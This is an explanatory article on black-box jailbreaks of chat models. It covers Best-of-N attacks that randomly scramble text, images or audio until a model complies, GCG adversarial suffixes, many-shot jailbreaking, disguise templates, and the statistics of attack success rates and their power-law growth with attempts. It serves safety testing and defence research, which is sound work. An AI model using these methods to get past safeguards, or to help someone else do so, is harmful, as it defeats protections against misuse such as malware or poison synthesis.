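# Black-box jailbreaks: how simple, scalable attacks work and what they mean for AI safety testing

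## What is a black-box jailbreak, and what makes one simple, scalable and cheap?

A jailbreak is an input to a language model, or a method of producing inputs, that gets the model to give help its developer has tried to make it refuse, such as working malware or a synthesis route for a poison. The attack is black-box if the attacker only sends messages and reads the replies, as an ordinary customer can. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as elaborate role-play, and each one took some ingenuity. Researchers have since automated the process, sometimes with surprisingly simple methods. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did little more than randomly change how a request looked and resend it until one version got an answer.

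### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

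Safety training changes what the model tends to do more than what it has learned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. The two released products have identical weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves, and differ only in their safeguards. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, which removes some of the knowledge itself, but an attacker may still be able to reach whatever remains.

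Refusal is also a matter of chance. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_H$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

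$$p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Safety training pushes the probability of refusals up and the probability of harmful replies down. It seldom pushes the second number to exactly zero.

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model, given some harmful request, puts 99% on a token that starts a refusal and 1% on a token that starts an answer. At temperature 1, about one reply in a hundred starts to comply. At 0.5, about one in ten thousand does. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should refuse every time. (Real replies are less clear-cut, since a model can start to comply and then stop.) In practice,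 Hughes and colleagues found that commercial services still gave varying replies at temperature 0, because of rounding and the way the computation runs across many machines.

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the randomness can matter. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on 50 harmful requests. Asked once, the model gave harmful help on none of them. The researchers then repeated each request 100 times with the same wording, at the default temperature of the software running the model. For half of the requests, the same automated judge rated at least one reply harmful. The true share may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent and because picking the worst of 100 gives the judge 100 chances to err. The model is also old and weak. But the paper's description of what safety training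 had achieved in it, "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", fits the mechanism well.

### What the attacker can see

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It classes a jailbreak as a direct attack, meaning that the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that another person's AI system will read.

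*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to a model into levels by how much the user can see. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, send them and study the outputs, as a subscriber does in a chat window. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, for example through an interface that returns each word's probability along with the word. White-box access is full access, including to the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it.

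Those visible probabilities let a grey-box attacker see partial progress. The attacker might notice that a new wording raised the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, then keep that wording and build on it. When a black-box attempt fails, the attacker learns only that it failed. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list hiding the probabilities and limiting the customer's control over temperature among the defences open to a provider, though both also limit what honest users can do.

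Researchers draw the line between black-box and grey-box access in different places. Vassilev and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to receive confidence scores, while Casper and colleagues class access to sampling probabilities as grey-box. An attack described as black-box may therefore need information that a given provider does not return. The label also covers only the attacker's access to the target model, so a black-box attack can still involve examining the inside of another model. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use an unrelated open-weight model to work out which parts of a request trigger its refusals, then use that information to write prompts for a closed model. This helps the attacker because models tend to refuse the same things.

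### The gradient-based suffix attack

The best-known white-box attack shows what the extra access buys. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and added a string of tokens, a suffix, after it. They then adjusted the suffix to make one event more probable, namely that the reply would open by agreeing. For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and an agreeable opening $y^{*}$, they looked for the $s$ that makes the following as small as possible:

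$$-\log p(y^{*} \mid x, s).$$

The bet was that a model which has begun to agree will usually carry on.

Trying every possible token swap would take far too long, but someone with the model's weights can compute a gradient, which estimates how much each swap would help without running the model on each one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) then runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps to get their exact scores, keeps the best swap and repeats. Adding up the scores over many requests lets GCG search for a single suffix that works on all of them. A suffix fitted to 25 requests this way also worked on 98 of 100 new ones against Vicuna 7B, an open model of the time, and on 84 of 100 against Llama 2 7B.

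More surprisingly, suffixes built on open models also worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and got harmful replies to 86.6% from GPT-3.5 and 46.9% from GPT-4, but only 2.1% from Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

The white-box half of this result has held up. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. But the suffixes now mostly fail to transfer to closed models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, against other models. They worked roughly a fifth to a third of the time on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini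 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because these were prompt injections and the suffixes were built on one small model, while the 2023 team used as many as four models. Still, the results suggest that an attacker now has to work on a closed model directly to break it.

### Four properties that come apart

Discussions of jailbreaks tend to conflate several ways an attack can be easy. An attack is simple if it takes little skill or code, scalable if it reliably succeeds more often with more computing power, cheap if each success costs little, and universal if the same attack works for many different requests.

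GCG shows that an attack can have some of these properties without the others. A finished suffix is universal and costs almost nothing to use. Making one is not simple, because it requires model weights, the hardware to run them and someone who can operate the optimiser. The attack also scales poorly against closed models. Zou and colleagues found that extra computing improved transfer during the first half of the optimisation but then made it worse, apparently because the suffix was overfitting to the models used to make it.

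Hand-written templates, by contrast, wrap any request in a fixed scenario or format. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 black-box attacks under a shared limit on queries to the target. One set of eight templates, which disguise the request as a programming task, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models. That is simple and cheap, at least for someone who copies the templates rather than inventing them. Another set of eight averaged 24.1% and never succeeded against one of the models. Both sets run out after eight queries per request, so a higher query limit would not have raised their success rates. This is partly because He and colleagues sent each template only once, at temperature 0.

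Random variation shows the opposite pattern. In the same study, Best-of-N had succeeded on 43.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, after five queries each, compared with 60.5% for TAP, an attack in which a second language model writes and prunes the prompts. After 100 queries, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Best-of-N is simple and scalable, but whether it is cheap depends on the target, because a resistant model may take thousands of queries. It also doesn't produce a universal prompt that saves work on other requests. Each search finds a version of one request that worked once, and Hughes and colleagues found that such versions often fail when sent again.

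Whether an attack is cheap also depends on which resources the attacker is short of. ReNeLLM, an attack that has a language model rewrite each request, used an average of only 3.9 queries to the target in the *Fair ASR* comparison, but it may call the rewriting model many times before it sends anything to the target. He and colleagues count the two separately, which seems right because queries to the target expose the attacker to rate limits and account bans that don't apply to a model running on the attacker's own machine.

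A universal jailbreak can take a long time to find. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, reserves the term for a recipe that keeps working through the many exchanges a harmful project takes, rather than one that produces a single toxic remark. It reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although every system was eventually jailbroken. Seven hours is a lot of work for one answer, but not for a recipe that can be reused for a thousand answers and shared with other people. Simple, scalable attacks raise a different worry, because an attacker can spend money instead of relying on skill and doesn't have to find a recipe first.

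### How researchers run a test

To measure how well an attack works, researchers start with a fixed list of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues released one called AdvBench, with 500 instructions, alongside the suffix attack. HarmBench, released in 2024, has 200 requests in its standard text set. Hughes and colleagues used 159 direct requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright and those that depend on added context. The attack turns each request into one or more prompts, and the target model replies. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the reply counts as harmful help. The attack normally moves on from a request after the first success or when it reaches the query limit.

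The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests that gave way. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ requests, $y_{i,b}$ for the reply to the $b$-th query about it, and $G = 1$ when the judge finds harmful help and 0 otherwise. With a budget of $N$ queries per request,

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1 \le b \le N} G(x_i, y_{i,b}).$$

Because the formula takes the maximum, one success among the $N$ tries counts the same as $N$ successes. In the Llama 2 experiment, with 50 requests and 100 tries each, the success rate would be 50% even if only 25 of the 5,000 replies were harmful, each to a different request. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its $N$. The choice of judge can change the rate just as much. One attack in the study by Nguyen and colleagues scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded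 the content.

### Why access matters

A company can block direct white-box attacks by keeping its model's weights private, and grey-box attacks by also hiding the output probabilities. Black-box attacks go through the interface that every customer uses, so the company cannot block them unless it stops selling the product. Vassilev and colleagues call them the most practical attacks for this reason.

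Companies can restrict who uses a model and how much they use it. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, but Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, with some of those safeguards relaxed, to vetted people and organisations. Providers also cap usage and suspend accounts, and Chen and colleagues fairly criticise many published attacks for assuming hundreds of queries without accounting for such limits.

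Casper and colleagues argue that testers need more than black-box access for a serious audit, because the space of possible inputs is vast and queries alone are a poor way to find rare failures. A successful black-box attack proves that a model has a vulnerability, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that training against malicious attacks was improving, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Two questions remain. The first is how much, if at all, such attacks help a person with little skill and a modest budget misuse a current model. The second is what a test of safety training has to measure if anyone who meets a refusal can try again.

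## How does repeated random variation get past a refusal?

Hughes and colleagues discovered Best-of-N jailbreaking while testing models that accept spoken input. A single change to a recording of a harmful request, such as a different speed or some background noise, raised the success rate by about five percentage points at most. Combining several random changes and trying hundreds of times worked far better. The same approach also worked on text and images, and it succeeded against every leading model they tried. They told the other major developers about the attack through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, before publishing in December 2024.

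### The loop

The attack needs a short program, access to the target model and a judge. The program randomly changes the form of a harmful request while keeping it readable, which researchers call an augmentation, and sends the altered request to the target. If the judge finds no harmful help in the reply, the program makes a new random change to the original request and tries again, for up to N queries.

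For text, the program shuffles letters inside words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces some characters, so the request looks very carelessly typed. For images, it draws the words of the request in a picture and varies the font, size, colour, position and background. For audio, it varies the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and mixes in noise, music or other speech.

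Each attempt is independent of the others. The program does not keep the failed attempts that came closest to working and build on them, as GCG does with its suffixes, and it does not analyze why the model refused. This makes the attack inefficient but very easy to run, and an attacker can send as many attempts at once as the provider allows.

### Results on the models of 2024

Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests as text, and up to 7,200 as images or audio. GPT-4o judged the replies, and people then reviewed every reply it had flagged. Hughes and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it gave even incomplete information relevant to the harmful request. That standard is lenient, although they report that most of the successes were comprehensive.

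The table gives the share of requests that eventually got harmful help. A dash means that they did not test that combination.

| Model | Text, 100 tries | Text, 10,000 tries | Images, 7,200 tries | Audio, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 95% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% | 33% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 92% | 88% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 64% | 46% | 71% |
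| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When each plain request was sent once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro on none. Both models would have scored close to perfect on a conventional test.

Between 53% and 71% of the successes against the Claude and GPT models took no more than 100 tries, compared with 22% to 30% for the two Gemini models. Running 100 tries against GPT-4o cost about $9, including fees for the target model and the GPT-4o judge but not the human review. For the cheapest targets, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

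Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on the same model. Audio attacks were less predictable. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model most resistant to text attacks, the success rate was about ten percentage points higher with audio than with text.

Best-of-N also got through two defences that went beyond ordinary safety training. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan, combined circuit breaking with other measures that the company had not disclosed. The attack succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet at first, then on 67% after the researchers rewrote the general instructions that accompany each request. In most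 of those successes, Cygnet cut its reply short, but only after giving some harmful information.

Human review mattered most for the defended models. The reviewers rejected 1% of the replies that the judge had flagged from GPT-4o and 2% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 43% of those from the circuit-breaking model. When real successes are rarer, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of apparent successes. These mistakes also led to some undercounting, because the program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge wrongly declared success. If the search had continued, the model might have complied with some of the requests that the table counts as failures.

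### Does the variation do anything?

Because replies are random, someone who sends the same request 10,000 times might eventually get past a refusal without changing the wording. To test this, Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the results with 500 varied attempts. The varied attempts succeeded on about 23% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% to GPT-4o. These were 3.5 to 22 times the rates for plain repetition. With images, plain repetition never succeeded against Sonnet.

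Later results for plain repetition are mostly low too. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested it on 100 harmful requests as a baseline for other attacks. Going from 5 tries to 80 raised the success rate from 5% to 9% on Claude Sonnet 4, and from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o. The success rate on Llama 2 was also only 9% after 80 tries, far below the 50% that Nguyen and colleagues found for Llama 2 7B after 100. An informal check by hand lowered the 50% only to about 42%, so the judge's mistakes do not explain most of the gap. The two teams used different judges and software, and either could explain the rest. Plain repetition clearly works sometimes, but its success rate seems to depend heavily on the setup.

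Hughes and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they kept the variation in the prompts but set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in the replies. The text attack still worked on every model, though its success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Repeating an unchanged prompt at temperature 0 achieved almost nothing, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

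An attacker therefore needs a source of randomness, and changing the prompt is an effective one. In part of their experiment for *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature 0, then noticed that this was in effect a single attempt. They had to raise the temperature and run the whole experiment again. They now recommend that researchers count how many different replies a model gave before reporting a Best-of-N result.

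### Why variation beats repetition

A little probability shows how these results fit together. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the plain request gets harmful help, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average chance over all the variants that the program might produce. If the program draws a fresh variant each time, its chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - \bar{p})^N.$$

For plain repetition, $p_0$ replaces $\bar{p}$. Variation therefore helps whenever the variants' average success rate is higher than the plain request's, which can happen even if nearly all variants are useless.

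In an invented example, a model complies with a plain request once in 100,000 tries. Ninety-nine in 100 variants of the request do no better, but the other one works 30% of the time, so a randomly chosen variant has about a 0.3% chance of working. After 500 tries, an attacker who picks a new variant at random each time has a 78% chance of success, while an attacker who repeats the plain request has a 0.5% chance. An attacker who picks one variant at random and repeats it 500 times has only about a 1.5% chance, because that variant is probably one of the 99 that almost never work.

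Hughes and colleagues tested an approach similar to the third strategy on audio. When they applied the same audio changes on every attempt, the success rate still rose with more tries, but much more slowly than when they used new changes each time.

The formula does not explain why the average variant would do better than the plain request. One plausible reason is that safety training includes far more harmful requests in ordinary spelling than in scrambled form.

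### Why successful prompts often fail the second time

If Best-of-N uncovered real weaknesses in a model, its successful prompts should keep working. Hughes and colleagues resent each one 100 times at temperature 1. On average, the prompts got harmful help again 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The text rate varied widely between models, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

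The audio prompts were also fragile. One of the changes the program makes to a recording is partly random, so applying it twice produces two files that sound identical but differ slightly in their data. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a successful recording worked again about 15% of the time, and a remade version that sounded the same worked 10% of the time. Adding a polite word at each end of the request lowered the rate to about 2%.

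The successful changes also did not work on other requests. The researchers applied 480 random combinations of audio changes to the whole set of requests, and none worked on more than 4% of them. They then tried to build a universal combination, first by stacking the most promising changes by hand and later with two automated searches. Some combinations did better on the requests used to find them, but the gains did not carry over to new requests.

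The researchers found almost no pattern in which attempts succeeded. When they showed models a list of text prompts that had broken them and a list that had not, the models identified no difference. For audio, the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict which recordings would succeed, and the best scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The only other hint of a pattern was that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to describe the successful recordings as more robotic. Any pattern that exists is too weak to help an attacker much.

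Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns. The 30% repeat rate is low enough to support this, although it is much too high for the successes to be pure luck.

Suppose that in the invented example every variant had the same 0.3% chance of working. The attacker would still have a 78% chance of success within 500 tries, but a prompt that had worked once would work again only 0.3% of the time. When variants differ, successes come mostly from the better ones, and the average repeat rate is

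$$\frac{\overline{p^2}}{\bar{p}},$$

where $\overline{p^2}$ is the average of the squared chances. In the original example this comes to about 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks more like the case where some variants work better than others. Half of the requests had still not succeeded after 250 tries, so a typical variant of those requests must work well under 1% of the time. Yet prompts that had succeeded once worked again 46% of the time on average. Easy requests, for which almost any variant works, raise that average but probably don't explain all of it.

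The temperature 0 results support the same conclusion. When the researchers sent the successful prompts again at that setting, most either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time. So some of the random changes had made compliance the model's most likely reply, while others had only coincided with an unlikely one.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tries to measure the two kinds of luck separately. The experiments generate many variants of each request and then many replies to each variant. In the model that Biroli fits to the results, the chance that a variant gets harmful help is

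$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $\alpha$ is resistance that belongs to the request and that no variant removes, $\eta$ is extra resistance that changes from one variant to the next, and $T$ is the temperature.

The fitted values suggest that models can fail in quite different ways. For a typical request to Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the variants work less than 1% of the time, while the best work about 60% of the time. A variant that has succeeded once should succeed again about a third of the time. For a typical request to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, even the best variant works only about 7% of the time, and one that has succeeded once should succeed again about 5% of the time. An attack on Llama therefore finds some prompts that are more effective than others, while an attack on Gemma succeeds mostly by chance after many attempts.

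These numbers do not apply directly to typed attacks. Biroli mostly added noise to the models' internal representation of the text, which an ordinary customer cannot do, and tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. However, a further test that changed characters in the text showed the same general structure.

### The same requests are hard on every model

Individual prompts are unreliable, but the difficulty of the underlying requests is fairly stable across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by how many tries each took, then compared the models' rankings. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

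The rankings from two different models can match about as closely as those from two runs on one model. Repeated runs of the attack on GPT-4o mini with different random numbers produced rankings that had correlations of only 0.78 and 0.86 with each other. The exact number of tries was much less stable and could differ by a factor of ten or more for the same request.

The agreement suggests that developers have trained their models to guard the same topics most heavily, although some requests may be harder to answer in a way that satisfies the judge. Agreement between the circuit-breaking model and the others was lower, at 0.3 to 0.5. This fits with its different defence, which reacts to what the model is about to write as well as to how the request looks.

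The stable ranking means that an average success rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, so it can mislead a defender. An attack that succeeds on 78% of a mixed list of requests may still fail on the topics that matter most, or it may succeed on those and fail on less important ones.

### Combining the attack with others

Random variation doesn't make a request more persuasive, so it combines easily with attacks that do. Hughes and colleagues tried two kinds. For the GPT and Gemini models, an attacker model wrote a passage to go before the request and revised it until the same passage worked for several requests. This failed on the Claude models with text input, so in that case they used many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers had described in April 2024.

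Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of invented exchanges before the real request. In each exchange, a user asks for something harmful and the assistant provides it. Language models are good at continuing a pattern, so a long enough run of compliant answers can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Hughes and colleagues used 100 such exchanges, built from replies that Best-of-N had already obtained for other requests.

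The many-shot text alone worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random variation, it worked on 89% after 6,000 tries, compared with 74% for variation alone. The combination reached 74% in only 218 tries, about 28 times fewer than variation alone needed. In the formula above, the added text raises the chance of success on each try, and repeated tries raise the overall chance further.

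The reductions on other models were similar or larger. The combination needed 40 times fewer text queries on GPT-4o, 17 times fewer on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 85 times fewer on Gemini 1.5 Flash. For audio, the reductions on the Gemini models were around 200-fold. The largest reduction, 2,000-fold for images on Gemini 1.5 Flash, is due more to the opening passage than to the variation, since the two together needed only three tries.

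These ratios leave out the work of preparing the added text. That work matters less to an attacker with many requests, who can reuse the text, than to one who wants a single answer. The combined attack is also less simple, because someone has to find an opening that works and check that it still does.

Zhang and colleagues later combined repetition with a fixed disguise that presents the request as a programming task. They tested the combination on three small open-weight models protected by SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering it. The original Best-of-N attack succeeded on at most 3% of requests with 100 tries each, and the disguised request succeeded on less than 5% when sent once. Sending the disguised request up to 100 times succeeded on 67% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 22% to Qwen2.5 7B and 15% to Gemma 2 9B.

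When Zhang and colleagues counted only replies that gave practical, specific help, the successes fell to 24, 8 and 1 out of 100 requests. But the experiment still exposes a weakness in SAGE's design. The model assesses safety as part of writing its reply, so each new attempt is another chance for it to misjudge the request.

### Tests since 2024

The headline results come from models that are now about two years old, most of which had no separate classifier checking inputs and outputs. Google's interface offered a safety filter for Gemini, but Hughes and colleagues switched it off, reasonably assuming that an attacker would do the same. Their results therefore mainly test safety training, and may not hold for a current product with several layers of safeguards.

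Later work has reproduced the attack. With no defence in place, Zhang and colleagues found that 100 tries of the original text attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 92% to Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to Gemma 2 9B. These are small models from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the best current models. The version of the original paper that Hughes and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

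In *JALMBench*, a follow-up study on audio, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 600 variants of each of 246 spoken requests and played them to 12 models. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 65% to the audio version of GPT-4o, compared with 6% and 3% for a single plain recording. They set the models to always choose the most likely token, so nearly all the randomness came from the recordings.

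Repeated variation can get past a refusal in a small number of tries. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only 20 tries per request against ten open-source models. Changing speaker characteristics such as accent, age, emotion and language succeeded on 46% of requests, while changing the sound itself succeeded on 22%. A single plain recording succeeded on 7%, but some of the gain over it must come from having 20 tries instead of one.

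An added instruction telling the models to be careful cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 10%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests they refused from 17% to 46%. A separate filter on the incoming audio barely affected the attack, which still succeeded on 44% of requests. Feng and colleagues note that they tested open models in a controlled setting, and that commercial voice assistants may have quite different safeguards.

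None of these studies ran the original text attack on a leading model from 2026, so the nearest evidence comes from other automated attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of attack. In the strongest, a program searches through many prompts and keeps the promising ones. It succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. The Best-of-N figures instead give the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, so the newer models look safer than they would if both studies had counted the same way. The attacks were also more sophisticated than scrambled spelling, and we can't tell from their low success rate how the same models would hold up against 10,000 crude attempts.

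## Why does success keep rising with the number of attempts?

Claude Fable 5 gave harmful help in 5.0% of attempts in the red-team study, but how quickly an attack improves with more attempts depends largely on how the chance of success varies between requests. If every request had the same 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, 100 attempts would get harmful help on 99% of requests. If the attack always worked on 5% of requests and never on the others, the success rate would stay at 5% however many attempts were made. A test that tries each request once would give the same score in both cases, so that score alone can't predict the success rate after 100 attempts.

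### From one attempt to many

Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt on request $i$ succeeds. For Best-of-N, this is $\bar{p}$, the average over all variants. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for one request extends to a list of $n$ requests by averaging:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N.$$

If every $p_i$ is above zero, this rate eventually approaches 100%, though that may take more tries than anyone could afford.

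Suppose a list has three requests, whose chances of success per attempt are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The table shows the chance that each request has succeeded at least once after a given number of attempts.

| Tries | 10% request | 1% request | 0.1% request | Average (ASR@N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |
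| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Progress slows because the remaining requests are harder. Going from 10 tries to 100 raises the average success rate by about 32 percentage points, while the next 900 tries raise it by 30.

When requests differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate per attempt into the formula overestimates the success rate after repeated attempts. Here the average is 3.7%, which gives 98% after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 58%. The easiest request accounts for most of the 3.7%, and once an attempt on it has succeeded, further attempts on it don't raise the overall success rate.

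### Why the hardest requests set the pace

For a single request, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries, because each further try multiplies it by the same number, $1-p_i$. When $p_i$ is 1%, this chance halves every 69 tries. If all requests had this $p_i$, 500 tries would break more than 99% of them.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues to explain why failures persist for much longer on real lists of requests. They confirmed that the failure rate for each request falls exponentially with more tries. But on most models, the average failure rate over all 159 requests fell much more slowly, following a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in tries cuts the remaining failures by the same factor, whereas under an exponential, each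 fixed number of extra tries does this.

The hardest requests explain this. After $N$ attempts, requests with a $p_i$ well above $1/N$ have almost certainly been jailbroken, and those well below $1/N$ almost certainly have not. The share of requests not yet jailbroken is therefore roughly the share with a $p_i$ below $1/N$. If that share shrinks as a power of $1/N$, the overall failure rate follows a power law in $N$, even though each request's chance of still having failed falls exponentially.

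The Beta distribution gives an exact version of this result. It is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters:

$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

A small $\alpha$ puts many requests close to zero. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in Biroli's formula for variants.) Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the distribution gives the expected share of requests that remain unbroken:

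$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The fraction in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ is a constant, so for large $N$ only $\alpha$ affects how fast failures decline.

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, for example, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is 26% after 100 tries, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000, so about 40% of the requests still failing before each tenfold increase are still failing after it. If every request had the same 9% chance on each attempt, fewer than one in 10,000 would still be failing after 100 tries.

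Schaeffer and colleagues proved a result that does not depend on the Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if and only if the density of requests near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. They also found the same pattern when language models repeatedly attempted maths problems, so it is not specific to safety training. It can arise wherever someone keeps retrying a set of tasks that includes enough very hard ones.

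Llama 3 8B was an exception: the attack's success rate on it rose faster than any power law. According to the automated judge, the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so the list had no very hard requests to slow the rise.

### A curve for forecasting

Hughes and colleagues had found the power law by plotting their results, before anyone had this explanation for it. They fitted the curve

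$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b},$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Once the success rate is high, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost the same as the share of failures, so the curve agrees with the Beta result. At low success rates the two are quite different, and the theory gives less reason to expect a straight line. The slope $b$ was similar for many models, while $a$ varied widely. Models therefore differed more in how well they resisted at the start than in how quickly that resistance wore down.

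For example, a line through the earlier results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, has a $b$ of about 0.28. If extended, the line reaches 88% at 100,000 tries and 95% at about 3 million. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request may therefore need far more tries than the average suggests if that request is among the last few to succeed.

Hughes and colleagues tested how well the curve forecasts success by fitting it to the first 1,000 tries and extending it to the full 7,200 or 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. These errors are small enough for a developer to estimate roughly how much ten times as many tries would raise the success rate.

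The forecasts were accurate for models that ended with low success rates, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models that ended with high ones. GPT-4o's results curved slightly away from the straight line, in the attacker's favour. Success rates for a few other models, such as Claude 3 Opus, appeared to level off at large $N$, but Hughes and colleagues attribute this to undercounting caused by the judge's mistakes.

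Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, got better forecasts from less data by fitting the distribution of $p_i$ first. (They are a different team from the one that tested audio models.) They assumed a Beta distribution, estimated $\alpha$ from $n$ tries on each request, and then scaled up the success rate they had observed:

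$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$
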